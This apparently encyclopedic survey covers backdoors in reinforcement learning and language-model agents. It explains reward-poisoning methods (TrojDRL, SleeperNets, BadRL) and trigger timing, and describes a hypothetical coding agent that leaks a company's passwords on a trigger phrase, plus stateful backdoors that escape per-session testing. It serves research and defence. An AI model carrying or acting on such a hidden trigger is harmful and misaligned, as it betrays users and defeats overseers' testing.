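# Backdoors in reinforcement learning agents and language-model agents

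## What a backdoored policy is

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a machine-learning system before anyone uses it. The system works normally until a particular signal, the trigger, appears in its input, and then it does what the attacker chose. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers. *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (Yang, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) describes an early demonstration in which a network mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed limit sign, but otherwise recognised traffic signs correctly.

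Unlike a classifier, an agent acts, observes the result and acts again. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and an attacker can hide a backdoor there too. In early 2019, Yang and colleagues believed their work was the first on trojans in agents that make sequential decisions. The same year, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues presented *TrojDRL*, a tool they used to implant backdoors in agents that play Atari games. Language models that operate software on a user's behalf now raise the same concern.

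### A driving agent

An agent that drives a car along a highway receives a state s at each step, which might hold its own speed and the positions of nearby cars, or a camera image. It chooses an action a, such as keeping its lane, braking or merging left. The environment (the road and the other traffic, usually in a simulator) then moves to a new state and returns a number r, the reward. The designers define the reward, for example as a small positive value for progress and a large negative value for a collision. The agent's policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action in each state. In current systems π is a neural network, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network to maximize the total reward. An episode is one run, from the start to a completed merge or a crash.

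The agent rarely has the whole state of the road. It has only an observation, in which a van may hide a motorcycle. Papers on backdoors mostly use s for both the state and the observation. This does little harm as long as readers remember that a trigger changes what the agent observes and may leave the traffic itself unchanged.

The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of rewards from now on, in which later rewards count for less:

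G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the agent maximizes only the next reward. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

Nearly every attack involves three further quantities. The value V_π(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows π. The action value Q_π(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows π. The advantage, A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s), measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average. Suppose that in some state merging left has an action value of 8 and merging right has one of −2, and that the policy merges left nine times in ten and right otherwise. The value of the state is then 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, so merging left has an advantage of 1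 and merging right has one of −9. Many learning algorithms raise the probability of actions with positive advantage and lower that of the rest. Anyone who can distort the states and rewards used to estimate these quantities can therefore influence which actions the agent learns to prefer.

### Success and stealth

Write δ(s) for the state s with the trigger added. For a camera image, Kiourti and colleagues compute it as

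δ(s) = (1 − m) ∘ s + m ∘ Δ

where m is a mask that equals 1 at the pixels to overwrite and 0 elsewhere, Δ holds the new pixel values, and ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel. Write a⁺ for the target action, the one the attacker wants in triggered states. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, worked with a simulated driver whose task is to merge left and make room for a vehicle entering the highway. They chose "merge right" as a⁺, because a move to the right at the wrong moment can easily end in a collision.

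Their definition gives the attacker two aims. Let π be the clean policy that honest training would have produced and π⁺ the backdoored one.

- Success: make the average of π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)) over states s as large as possible.
- Stealth: make the average of |V_{π⁺}(s) − V_π(s)| over states s as small as possible, with both values taken in the ordinary environment, where no trigger appears.

The first aim covers every state, including those where merging right is disastrous. It needs a small change when actions are continuous, as with a steering angle, because a policy will almost never match a chosen number exactly. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore minimise the expected distance between a⁺ and the action taken, where distance is the largest difference in any one component of the action.

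The second aim doesn't require the two policies to behave alike, since two drivers can earn the same return and still drive differently. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, define a backdoor more strictly. Without the trigger, the probabilities that π⁺ gives to each action should also be close to those of π. They report that backdoored policies tend not to meet this requirement, and they build a detector based on the difference in action probabilities.

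Experimenters usually measure the two aims as percentages. For the attack success rate, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea record an episode without the trigger, then add the trigger to every observation in it and compute how often the policy would choose a⁺. The rate therefore covers only states that an undisturbed agent visits, and it doesn't measure what would have happened to the car after the first wrong choice. The benign return ratio is the backdoored agent's return without the trigger divided by a clean agent's return, which they cap at 100%.

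An attack's success rate and benign return ratio mean little unless they are read together. On the highway task, one attack in their comparison had a benign return ratio of 100% but a success rate of 0.2%, so the backdoor almost never worked. On a car-racing task, another attack reached 73% success, but the agent kept only 26.6% of the clean return, so nobody would deploy it. Their own attack scored 100% and 99% on the two measures in the highway task.

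### Why the clean policy matters

Kiourti and colleagues add a further condition. Write J(π) for the return a policy expects over an episode and J_δ(π) for the same quantity when the trigger is present. A clean policy must satisfy

|J(π) − J_δ(π)| < ε

for some small ε. In words, the trigger must make little difference to an agent that nobody has tampered with. Their purpose is to separate an implanted backdoor from sensitivities that the clean policy already had. If the "trigger" were a strip of tape across the camera lens, almost any driving policy might crash, and a crash would be no evidence of tampering.

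Comparison with the clean policy also shows when the choice of target action inflates the attack success rate. If a⁺ were "keep lane", a clean driver would show a high success rate without any attack, because it keeps its lane most of the time anyway. Kiourti and colleagues avoid this problem by defining success as J_δ(π) − J_δ(π⁺), which is how much lower the backdoored agent's return is than a clean agent's when both face the same trigger. A study that reports only how often the backdoored policy picks a⁺ would ideally give the same figure for the clean policy.

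The SleeperNets experiments with a Bitcoin-trading agent show how the condition affects the choice of trigger. Rathbun and colleagues added a separate yes-or-no input as the trigger and left the market data, such as price and trading volume, unchanged. If the trigger had changed the price, the target action might have been the correct trade, and the attack would have been closer to feeding false data to a policy without a backdoor than to activating a backdoor.

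The backdoors described so far are targeted, meaning that the attacker wants the agent to take one particular action. In an untargeted backdoor, the attacker wants the agent to fail in any way. The untargeted policy that Kiourti and colleagues train acts almost at random once it observes the trigger. *PolicyGuard* (2026) covers both kinds by defining a backdoored policy as one that wins in ordinary states and fails in triggered states. Untargeted backdoors are naturally measured by the loss of return, since there is no target action a⁺ to count.

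A backdoor can also make an agent pursue the attacker's own goal. Yang and colleagues trained a single network to cross a grid to the user's destination in one corner or, after a trigger, to the attacker's destination in another. In this attack, a whole hidden policy replaces a⁺. Their agent also shows that stealth in the training environment may not hold elsewhere. On an empty grid larger than the one it had trained on, it went to the attacker's corner although no trigger had appeared.

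### Where the attacker gets in

An attacker needs some influence over how the policy is made, and studies differ greatly in how much they assume. An attacker who controls the training machine can read and change states and rewards, and one that Kiourti and colleagues call "strong" can also override the agent's actions. A simulator's developer may have much less access, because many simulators only receive actions and send back states, while the user's own code computes the rewards. Rathbun and Lin's group showed that even this limited access can be enough to plant a backdoor. They also demonstrated the attack on a small wheeled robot, which accelerated into a collision at a crossing when it observed the trigger.

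Another attacker supplies recorded data, such as driving logs, that someone else uses to train a policy. Finally, an attacker can release a finished model. Yang and colleagues imagined a trojaned agent in a model-sharing marketplace, where people would choose it because it performs well in ordinary tests. Yu and colleagues also assume a defender who has downloaded or outsourced the final policy and lacks the resources to retrain it. In every case, the attacker must still expose the agent to the trigger later, which is sometimes harder than planting the backdoor.

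### Close cases

Some other failures look much like a triggered backdoor from the passenger seat.

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network without a backdoor err. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) tests three learning algorithms on four Atari games and finds that policies from all three are vulnerable. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) stresses that the policy π stays fixed in such attacks, and the attacker changes only the state that the agent perceives. A backdoor attacker changes π first. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea point out that adversarial examples often require fresh computation for each observation and precise access to the agent's sensors, whereas a backdoor attacker can reuse one trigger. However, an adversarial example against one policy often works on others trained for the same task, while a trigger should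 work only on the policy that carries the backdoor.

An opponent can exploit a normally trained policy without tampering with its inputs. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) took simulated humanoid robots that had already learned to play against each other, froze one robot's policy and trained a new opponent against it. In a game where a runner must get past a blocker, the new blocker won 86% of episodes, against 47% for a normal one, without ever standing up. When the experimenters hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99%, so the blocker's strange posture evidently worked by affecting what the runner observed. The runner had this weakness without anyone tampering with its training, so it is not a backdoor, although a spectator could not tell it from one triggered by another agent's movement.

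Poisoning that replaces the whole policy does not meet the definition of a backdoor, because it involves tampering but no trigger. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, consider an attacker who alters rewards or the environment's dynamics during training until the agent adopts a policy of the attacker's choosing. The agent then behaves as the attacker wishes all the time, so an owner who knows what good driving looks like has a chance of noticing in ordinary tests.

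Ordinary training flaws can also cause rare failures that testing misses. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had trained for 300,000 episodes and fell about once in every 110,000. No attacker was involved, and random testing on a normal budget could easily have missed the fault. They note that a tester needs at least 1/ε episodes to be confident that a failure rate is below some ε. A backdoor is harder to detect this way, because if its trigger never occurs in the test environment, running more episodes will not reveal it.

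Neither rarity nor a reusable trigger, then, distinguishes a backdoor from a flaw. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 normally trained image and text models and found 315 of what they call natural backdoors. One image classifier put about 94% of 50,000 test images in the same wrong class when a fixed patch covered 0.9% of the picture. They argue that such weaknesses are as dangerous as implanted ones because an attacker can exploit both equally. That seems right for a user of the model, but the distinction still matters to anyone asking whether a supplier or a simulator is trustworthy. Kiourti and colleagues' condition draws the distinction correctly, because a natural backdoor already disturbs the clean policy. The study tested classifiers, so it doesn't show how common such reusable weaknesses are in policies.

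### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop by software called the harness. The harness gives the model a context with the user's request, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes a tool call, for instance to open a file. The harness executes the call and adds the result to the context, and the model writes its next call from the updated context. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the harness stops it.

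The earlier terms apply to language-model agents with little change. The context is the state s, a tool call or message is an action, and the model is the policy. The environment is the files, programs and websites that the tools reach. Murphy describes a chatbot conversation as an episode whose length depends on both the chatbot and the user. Rewards may be absent once the agent is in use, but the definition needs them only to measure performance on normal work, and the share of tasks completed can measure that instead.

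Suppose an agent that fixes bugs in a company's code has a backdoor that responds to a certain phrase in a bug report. The action it then takes is the payload, for example a tool call that sends the company's passwords to an outsider. The backdoor succeeds if the agent carries out the payload when the phrase is present, and it is stealthy if the agent otherwise fixes as many bugs as a clean model would. A clean model that reads the same phrase should carry on with the repair. This distinguishes a backdoor from prompt injection, in which text in the context causes an untampered model to make the harmful call.

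Two details change for language-model agents. An action is now text, and many different calls could leak the same passwords, so it makes more sense to count payloads by their effect than by an exact match with a⁺. The trigger also lasts longer. A car drives past a sticker and the next camera image is clean, but a phrase in the context normally stays there, so every later state in that episode is also triggered unless the harness removes the phrase.

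## Why a triggered action does more harm in a sequence of decisions

If a backdoored driving agent merges right at the wrong moment, its next observation may show a damaged car, or the episode may be over, whereas a backdoored classifier that mislabels one picture does not affect the next. The common claim that acting in sequence "amplifies" a backdoor covers four effects, each of which needs separate evidence.

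A triggered action does more harm in a sequence of decisions partly because it changes every later state. Cui, Han and colleagues (2023) argue in *BadRL* that this can make backdoors more hazardous in agents than in classifiers. The action may reduce the immediate reward only slightly and still lead to a state from which the agent can get little further reward.

The effects of a short trigger can also outlast it. The car is already out of position, and the agent may also remember the trigger and keep acting on it. Language-model agents store text in plans and memories and read it again later. In *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), triggers persisted in 78% of attacks through an agent's memory and 44% of attacks through its planning when the agent used a GPT-based model.

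A long deployment gives the attacker many chances to trigger the backdoor because the agent makes many decisions. The same would be true of a classifier that sorts a million pictures.

The remaining effect occurs during training, because an agent that learns by interacting with its environment produces its own data. If an attacker's altered rewards make a driving agent brake a little too readily, its next batch of training data will contain more slow traffic and less overtaking. Cui and colleagues contrast this with training on recorded data, where altering one step leaves the rest of the recording unchanged. The poisoning rate β can therefore understate an attacker's influence on an agent that learns by interaction. This doesn't always help the attacker, since the changed data can also worsen the agent's ordinary driving and expose the attack.

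### The cost of one wrong action

The performance difference lemma gives the exact cost of departing from a policy. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) names a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the first to state it. For any two policies π and π′ that start in state s₀,

V_{π′}(s₀) − V_π(s₀) = E_{π′}[ A_π(s₀, a₀) + γ A_π(s₁, a₁) + γ² A_π(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The left side is the gap in expected return. On the right, E_{π′} averages over episodes in which π′ chooses the actions, so s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that π′ visits. The advantages, however, are those of π. Each one compares the action that π′ took with π's average choice in the same state, assuming that π chooses all later actions.

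*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves the lemma in a few lines. On average, A_π(s_t, a_t) equals r_t + γ V_π(s_{t+1}) − V_π(s_t). When this is multiplied by γ^t and summed over the steps, the value of each later state cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves the discounted reward that π′ collects, minus V_π(s₀).

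To apply the lemma to a backdoor, let π be the clean policy and let π′ be the backdoored agent's behavior when the attacker shows the trigger at certain steps. Suppose first that the trigger appears only at step k and that the agent otherwise acts like π. The advantages of π's own actions average zero, so only the term for step k remains, and the change in return is the average of γ^k A_π(s_k, a⁺). In the earlier merging example, merging right had an advantage of −9, so one triggered merge lowers the return by 9 units, discounted to the start of the episode. That loss includes the later consequences of the merge, because the action value of merging right includes them.

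If the trigger stays in view, later triggered actions can add to the harm, and how much they add depends on where the backdoored agent is by then. A second "merge right" may be harmless on a wide hard shoulder but fatal beside a barrier. Attack success rates computed from recorded drives don't measure this difference.

The lemma holds for trivial errors as well as severe ones, so it doesn't show that a triggered action always does more harm in a sequence of decisions. Suppose a task gives one unit of reward per step for 200 steps, without discounting. The attacker shows the trigger once, at step 50, and the agent takes the target action.

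- If the agent needs five steps to get back on course and earns nothing during them, it loses 5 of 200 units, or 2.5% of the return.
- If the action ends the episode after step 50, the agent loses the remaining 150 units, or 75%.

The attack success rate is 100% in both cases, but one loss is thirty times the other. The measured loss also depends on discounting. With γ = 0.95, ending the episode after step 50 removes only about 7.7% of the discounted return measured from the start, because an agent that looks two seconds ahead gives little weight to later steps. A study that reports only discounted return may therefore make a late crash look minor.

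### When small errors compound

The best-known result on compounding errors comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner's shortfall can grow with the square of the length of the task. In the version given by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate ε, averaged over the states that the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the learner's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

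*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives an informal bound on the expected loss over a task of T steps. If the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, its first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). Suppose that it never recovers and incurs the maximum loss of 1 at each of the T − t + 1 steps from t onwards. Multiplying the probability by the loss and adding over t gives a total of at most about T²ε, and never more than T. For a 200-step task with one mistake per thousand steps, the sum is about 19. If each mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the expected loss would be 0.2.

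The T² bound therefore depends on a pessimistic assumption about what happens after a mistake. The training data cover only the states the expert visits, so the learner is not guaranteed to behave sensibly in any others. Ross and colleagues also prove a milder bound, in which ε is the error rate on the states the learner visits. If no single wrong action adds more than u to the total loss when the expert takes over afterwards, the excess loss is at most uTε. With u = 5, as in the recoverable case above, the learner loses at most 1 unit on the same 200-step task. In the worst case, u is as large as T and the bound is again T²ε.

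Whether the shortfall must grow with the square of the task's length depends on the assumptions. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this growth in general, even one that can consult the expert during its own practice. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the growth is only linear when the expert is deterministic and the learner uses one shared policy for all time steps, trained with a standard logarithmic loss. If the total reward available stays fixed as the task gets longer, the shortfall need not grow at all. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, they found that it did not grow.

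The favourable results limit the total shortfall from accidental mistakes in training without an attacker, but they offer little protection against a backdoor. An attacker adds a mistake on purpose and can activate it at the worst moment, so the harm from a single mistake matters more than the average rate of mistakes. Foster and colleagues define a recoverability parameter μ, the most return that any one wrong action can lose if the expert acts from then on. If an agent otherwise behaves like the expert, μ also limits the return that a single triggered action can lose.

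### Many exposures

If each exposure to the trigger independently causes a crash with probability p, the probability of at least one crash in n exposures is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, the probability of at least one crash in 100 exposures is about 63%. A backdoor that rarely causes a crash in a short test can therefore be dangerous in a vehicle that passes the trigger every day.

Independence between exposures is a strong assumption. Suppose the trigger always causes a crash in cars with one model of camera, which 1% of cars have, and never in other cars. The crash rate across the fleet is 1% per exposure, but showing the trigger 100 times to one randomly chosen car still gives a 1% chance of a crash, because repetition doesn't change which camera the car has. Repetition also doesn't raise the chance of a crash if a deterministic policy receives exactly the same observation each time. And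 an operator who notices a near miss may withdraw the vehicle, which prevents later exposures.

Dependence between decisions can also favour the attacker. A backdoor that counts exposures and acts on the hundredth has an average rate of 1% but is certain to act within 100 exposures. *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (2026) studies language-model agents that store an attack's progress in persistent memory between sessions. One of its designs tracks conditions over several sessions and attacks once all of them are met. If testers started each session with an empty memory, they would measure a success rate of zero, and no formula could recover the real risk from that figure.

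### Choosing the moment

If some wrong actions cost thirty times as much as others, an attacker has good reason to wait for them. BadRL does this with an "attack value", defined as

Q*(s, π*(s)) − Q*(s, a⁺)

where π* is an optimal policy and Q* its action value. This is the return lost by taking the target action once and playing optimally afterwards, so it is the single surviving term of the performance difference lemma, with its sign reversed and without the discount. For the highway driver it would be small on an empty road and large with a lorry alongside. Cui and colleagues give the example of the Atari game Breakout, where a trigger in the opening state may have no bearing on whether the agent eventually fails.

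The attacker first estimates Q* in a simulator. It then considers only states in which a particular ordinary action would be best, keeps a running list of their attack values, and adds the trigger when a new state's value ranks in the top k per cent of that list. It selects states this way during both training and deployment. During training, it also alters rewards and, in the stronger version, actions, so that a⁺ appears rewarding in the chosen states. BadRL also tunes the triggers, rather than using one fixed patch, so that learning the ordinary task reinforces the response to the trigger. This reduces the number of steps that need poisoning.

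Cui and colleagues report a β of 0.003% of all training steps for BadRL, against 0.025% for TrojDRL. Their Pong results are the most useful evidence on timing because both attacks produced the target action in at least 99% of triggered states. BadRL triggered 4.7% of the states and cut performance by 100%, while TrojDRL triggered 12.5% and cut it by 88%. The gap in damage was far larger in Breakout, but TrojDRL's backdoor worked only 27% of the time there, so that comparison doesn't separate the effect of good timing from that of a more reliable backdoor. TrojDRL was also not designed to be sparse. It shows the trigger at consecutive steps until the agent fails, and measures the time to failure.

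*TooBadRL* (2025) likewise optimizes when the trigger appears, which part of the observation it alters, and by how much. For all such attacks, the attacker needs a backdoored policy, a rough knowledge of how the task works, and the ability to show the trigger at a chosen moment. Timing the trigger is easier with control of a camera feed than with a sticker on a road sign.

BadRL fixes the target action in advance and picks good moments for it. In *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers*, Wei, Han and colleagues (2025) plan the policy and the trigger together. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent's task, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Their trigger slightly changes how the environment responds to the agent's actions, for instance through a motor that runs out of step, without altering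 what the agent observes. The attacker only partially observes the state and decides when to interfere based on a short memory of its observations.

One method treats the backdoor attack as a game between two cooperating players. One player chooses the agent's policy, the other chooses the interference, and both maximize the attacker's reward. Without interference, the policy must still earn at least a set share of the best possible return. As long as the policy meets this requirement, the algorithm trains both players to increase the attacker's reward. Otherwise, it trains only the policy, and only on its official task.

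The test uses a 6 × 6 grid with two kinds of prize and several traps. The robot normally slips sideways 20% of the time, and the attacker can raise this to 60% or lower it to zero. When the policy was allowed to fall up to 20% short of the optimum, its return was 13.49 without the trigger and 1.27 with it. When the policy had to be optimal, its return with the trigger was 7.67.

The last figure helps interpret the first two. Honest training could also produce an exactly optimal policy, and the optimum here is at most about 16.9, since 13.49 is at least 80% of it. Even a robot that makes no concession to the attacker loses a good deal of its score when the floor becomes more slippery. By the test that Kiourti and colleagues proposed, this part of the damage is ordinary sensitivity, not a backdoor. The 20% allowance lets the attacker lower the score further, from 7.67 to 1.27. An owner who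 accepts any near-optimal policy leaves room for an attacker to plan this extra damage.

### What limits the damage

Agents keep observing and can correct themselves, which is why u or μ may be small. How well learned policies do this has to be measured. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added small errors to the actions of simulated robots in 12 manipulation tasks and measured whether the resulting deviation grew. In one lifting task, with the rest of the recorded actions replayed unchanged, the deviation clearly grew from 70% of the starting points over 8 steps, but from only 21% over 24 steps. The deviation grew mostly in the early steps and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the first few steps would exaggerate the eventual error.

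When the robot's policy could replan at every step, the deviation often stopped growing but seldom shrank. Goyal suggests that successful demonstrations give a policy few examples of recovery to learn from. However, the errors were about as large as the policies' normal ones, and a deliberate wrong merge is a much bigger disturbance.

Feedback can even make errors larger. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task when a smooth, deterministic policy imitates an expert, even in a physical system that damps disturbances by itself. In a simulation designed to be difficult, sending no commands led to larger errors at first but eventually to smaller ones than every learned policy they tried. Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem, and planning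 several actions at a time reduced it in their simulation. So a backdoored agent that drives well before the trigger won't necessarily recover well after it.

A policy that chooses each action from the current observation alone has no memory of an earlier trigger. Once the trigger disappears, it can affect later actions only through the changes it caused in the agent's situation.

Finally, steering an agent to a precise distant goal is harder than making it fail. One bad action may be enough to cause a crash, but a detour to the attacker's address needs a long run of suitable actions. If the attacker needs 20 particular actions and gets each with 95% probability, independently, the whole sequence succeeds only 36% of the time. Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, steered untampered Pong agents to hit the middle fifth of the opponent's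 line instead of simply losing. They trained a second network to alter each observation in turn, with full access to the victim's network during that training. This gave them far more control than an attacker who can only show a fixed trigger once.

A backdoor can reduce this difficulty if it contains a whole hidden policy, like the one Yang and colleagues trained to cross a grid to the attacker's corner. Such a policy can correct its errors on the way, so feedback then helps the attacker. But the policy must stay in control for the entire journey, so either the trigger must remain visible or the agent must remember it.

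## Implanting a backdoor by altering observations and rewards during training

A reinforcement learning algorithm learns from recorded steps, each containing an observation, an action and a reward. An attacker who falsifies a tiny share of those steps can plant a backdoor without changing the learning algorithm or the network's design. Kiourti and colleagues showed this with TrojDRL on Atari agents trained with an actor-critic algorithm, which trains two networks together. The actor is the policy π, and the critic estimates the value V(s) of each state.

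### TrojDRL step by step

The attacker decides before training which steps to poison and spaces them at regular intervals. At each of those steps:

1. The attacker stamps the trigger on the observation, so the agent receives δ(s) instead of s. In the Atari tests the trigger is a grey square of 3 × 3 pixels in the top left corner, a part of the image that should not matter to the game.
2. The agent chooses an action. A "weak" attacker accepts it. A "strong" attacker overrides it, with a⁺ at one poisoned step and some other action at the next.
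3. The attacker replaces the reward with +1 if the action was a⁺ and with −1 if it was not. These are the two ends of the normal reward scale.
4. The algorithm updates both networks from poisoned and ordinary steps together, as it would in honest training.

The strong attacker represents a company that trains the agent for its owner, such as a cloud provider. The weak attacker tampers only with the environment, such as a simulator, while the owner trains the agent on trusted machines. Kiourti and colleagues point out that this owner can watch the training directly, so the weak attacker has a greater need to avoid detection.

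### Why rewarding the target action is not enough

For each recorded step, the algorithm shifts the policy's parameters in proportion to

A(s_t, a_t) · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

The gradient ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the direction that makes the action a_t more probable. The advantage sets the size of the step in that direction, and a negative advantage reverses the step. The algorithm estimates the advantage as the return that followed the action minus the critic's estimate V(s_t). A reward therefore changes the policy only if it differs from what the critic predicted.

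Suppose, ignoring later rewards, that the attacker forces a⁺ at every triggered step and always sets the reward to +1. At first the critic predicts 0, so a⁺ has an advantage of 1 and becomes more likely. But the critic learns from the same steps and soon predicts 1 for any state with a grey square in the corner, regardless of what the agent does there. The advantage of a⁺ is then 0, and the policy stops moving towards it.

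The −1 reward prevents this. If the agent receives +1 for the target action a⁺ on half the triggered steps and −1 for another action on the other half, the critic's prediction settles near 0, so a⁺ keeps an advantage of 1 and the other actions keep an advantage of −1. When Kiourti and colleagues left out the −1 reward in the game Breakout, the attack failed.

Under the weak attack, the mix of actions changes as the agent learns. If the agent picks a⁺ in triggered states with probability p, the critic's prediction is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. At p = 0.9 this is 0.8, so the advantage is only 0.2 for a⁺ but −1.8 for any other action. Late in training, the agent therefore learns mostly from the few times it picks another action.

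The untargeted version deliberately uses the effect that undermines a one-sided reward. At every triggered step, the attacker substitutes a random action and sets the reward to +1 whatever the action. No action gets a higher reward than average, so the triggered policy acts almost at random.

### Results in five Atari games

For the targeted attacks, Kiourti and colleagues poisoned 20,000 of 80 million training states, so β was 0.025%. The backdoored agents chose a⁺ in 99% to 100% of triggered states in all five games. Untargeted attacks needed 80,000 to 320,000 poisoned states (at most 0.4%), depending on the game. An earlier version of the work found that smaller triggers required more poisoning.

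The damage was measured by starting from a random point in a game and showing the trigger at every step until the agent lost a life. The table gives the average number of steps this took and, in brackets, the average number of points the agent gained in that time. The clean policy was tested with the same trigger.

| Game | Strong targeted | Weak targeted | Untargeted | Clean policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
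| Breakout | 24 (1) | 27 (1) | 32 (2) | 822 (250) |
| Q*bert | 34 (70) | 35 (658) | 68 (965) | 570 (7,890) |
| Seaquest | 33 (10) | 40 (7) | 124 (32) | 274 (220) |
| Space Invaders | 75 (2) | 140 (13) | 102 (50) | 221 (161) |
| Crazy Climber | 423 (0) | 483 (0) | 446 (0) | 664 (13,870) |

In Breakout the ball takes about 20 steps to return to the paddle, so a triggered agent typically misses one of the next balls. In Crazy Climber the times to failure differ little relative to their standard deviations of 380 to 480 steps, but a triggered agent gained no points, presumably because it stopped climbing. Measuring only time to failure would have missed nearly all of this damage.

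The weak attack did almost as well as the strong one in most games, so an attacker can implant a backdoor by controlling the environment's outputs, without dictating the agent's actions.

The backdoor also didn't visibly worsen ordinary play. In the first version of the Breakout experiment, backdoored agents lasted between 621 and 741 steps on average when the trigger never appeared, against 613 for a clean agent. The clean agent lasted 723 steps with the trigger in view. All these averages lie well within one standard deviation of each other, so the grey square evidently didn't impair the clean agent.

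In Breakout, Kiourti and colleagues found that 20,000 poisoned states implanted the backdoor when spread evenly over training, but not when concentrated at the start, middle or end. They don't explain why. The agent may forget an early lesson over tens of millions of ordinary steps, and a single burst may cover too few game situations at any stage. Using more poisoned states did not solve the problem, because with 1 million, or 1.25% of the total, the agent failed to learn the game.

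### Why no fixed reward suits every task

TrojDRL uses static reward poisoning. In every triggered state, the attacker gives a reward of +c for the target action a⁺ and −c for any other action, with c fixed in advance. Setting c = 1 is enough to implant the backdoor in Atari. Whether it is enough in other environments depends on the rewards that follow the action, because the agent maximizes its total return, not just the immediate reward.

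In the merging driver example, the action values were 8 for merging left and −2 for merging right. If all of this value comes from later rewards and c = 1, a driver that observes the trigger can expect −1 + 8 = 7 from merging left and 1 − 2 = −1 from merging right, so it will ignore the trigger. The attacker's rewards for the two actions differ by 2c, which must be greater than the 10-point difference in action values, so c has to exceed 5.

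Rathbun and colleagues turned this into a proof in *SleeperNets*, with two very small tasks.

In one task, a⁺ ends the episode at the start state, while another action takes the agent to a state where it survives for ever and collects c at each step. If the trigger is present at the start, a⁺ earns c and nothing more. The other action earns

−c + γc + γ²c + … = −c + γc / (1 − γ)

Whenever γ is above 2/3, the agent gets more by ignoring the trigger than by obeying it, which gets it c. The published proof gives 1/2 because its sum starts one step too early, but the conclusion is the same. At γ = 0.95, the agent gets 18c by ignoring the trigger, so the attack doesn't succeed.

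In the other task, the attack succeeds but isn't stealthy. Two routes lead to a finish with reward c, a fast one through one intermediate state and a slow one through two. The trigger appears in each intermediate state with probability β, and an agent that has learned the backdoor receives +c when it does. The slow route's extra state therefore adds βc on average, but it also delays the finish by one step, which lowers the agent's return by (1 − γ)c. If β is greater than 1 − γ, the slow route has the higher expected return. The agent then takes it even when no trigger appears, so its ordinary performance suffers.

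Both proofs fix c first and then choose a task whose ordinary rewards match it, so they don't show that any single task defeats the attack for every c. An attacker who knows the task can raise c, but that makes detours through triggered states more attractive. A c large enough to make the agent obey the trigger can therefore be too large to prevent detours. For example, if the ordinary rewards in both tasks are 1, with γ = 0.99 and β = 0.5%, the surviving agent obeys the trigger only if c is at least 49.5, but any c above about 2 makes the slow route worthwhile. The strong version of TrojDRL partly avoids the problem of detours because it forces a⁺ at only half of the poisoned steps and the rewards it assigns average zero.

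A separate group found the same conflict in practice. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDOOR*, tried a range of fixed rewards on six standard control tasks with 38 different backdoors, and no single value worked for all of them. A higher reward strengthened the backdoor and weakened the ordinary task. They then applied TrojDRL's ±1 rule in 13 combinations of task and learning algorithm. The average attack success rate was 57.6%, but the individual results are more informative:

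- On a lunar landing task, the agent kept 99% of its normal performance and the backdoor succeeded only 41% of the time, so the reward was too small.
- On a task where a simulated one-legged robot hops forward, the backdoor succeeded 99.5% of the time and the agent kept only 44% of its normal performance, so the reward was too large.

Ma and colleagues address the problem of choosing c by adjusting the reward during training. Their attacker waits until the agent has begun to learn its task, raises the reward while the backdoor lags behind, and lowers it later if ordinary performance drops. With a single backdoor, this gave an average success rate of 85.0% and kept 93.9% of normal performance. The method is practical but offers no guarantee, and the attacker has to monitor both the ordinary task and the backdoor throughout training.

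### Subtracting the future

SleeperNets removes the competition between the payment and the later rewards. Rathbun and colleagues call this dynamic reward poisoning, because the altered reward depends on the state and on the agent's current policy. When the agent takes action a in a triggered state and arrives in s′, its reward becomes

1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

The term 1[a = a⁺] equals 1 if the agent chose the target action and 0 otherwise. The rest subtracts the discounted value of wherever the agent ends up. The return from any state is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state, so the value of a triggered state is

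V(δ(s)) = E[ 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′) + γV(s′) ] = π(a⁺ | δ(s))
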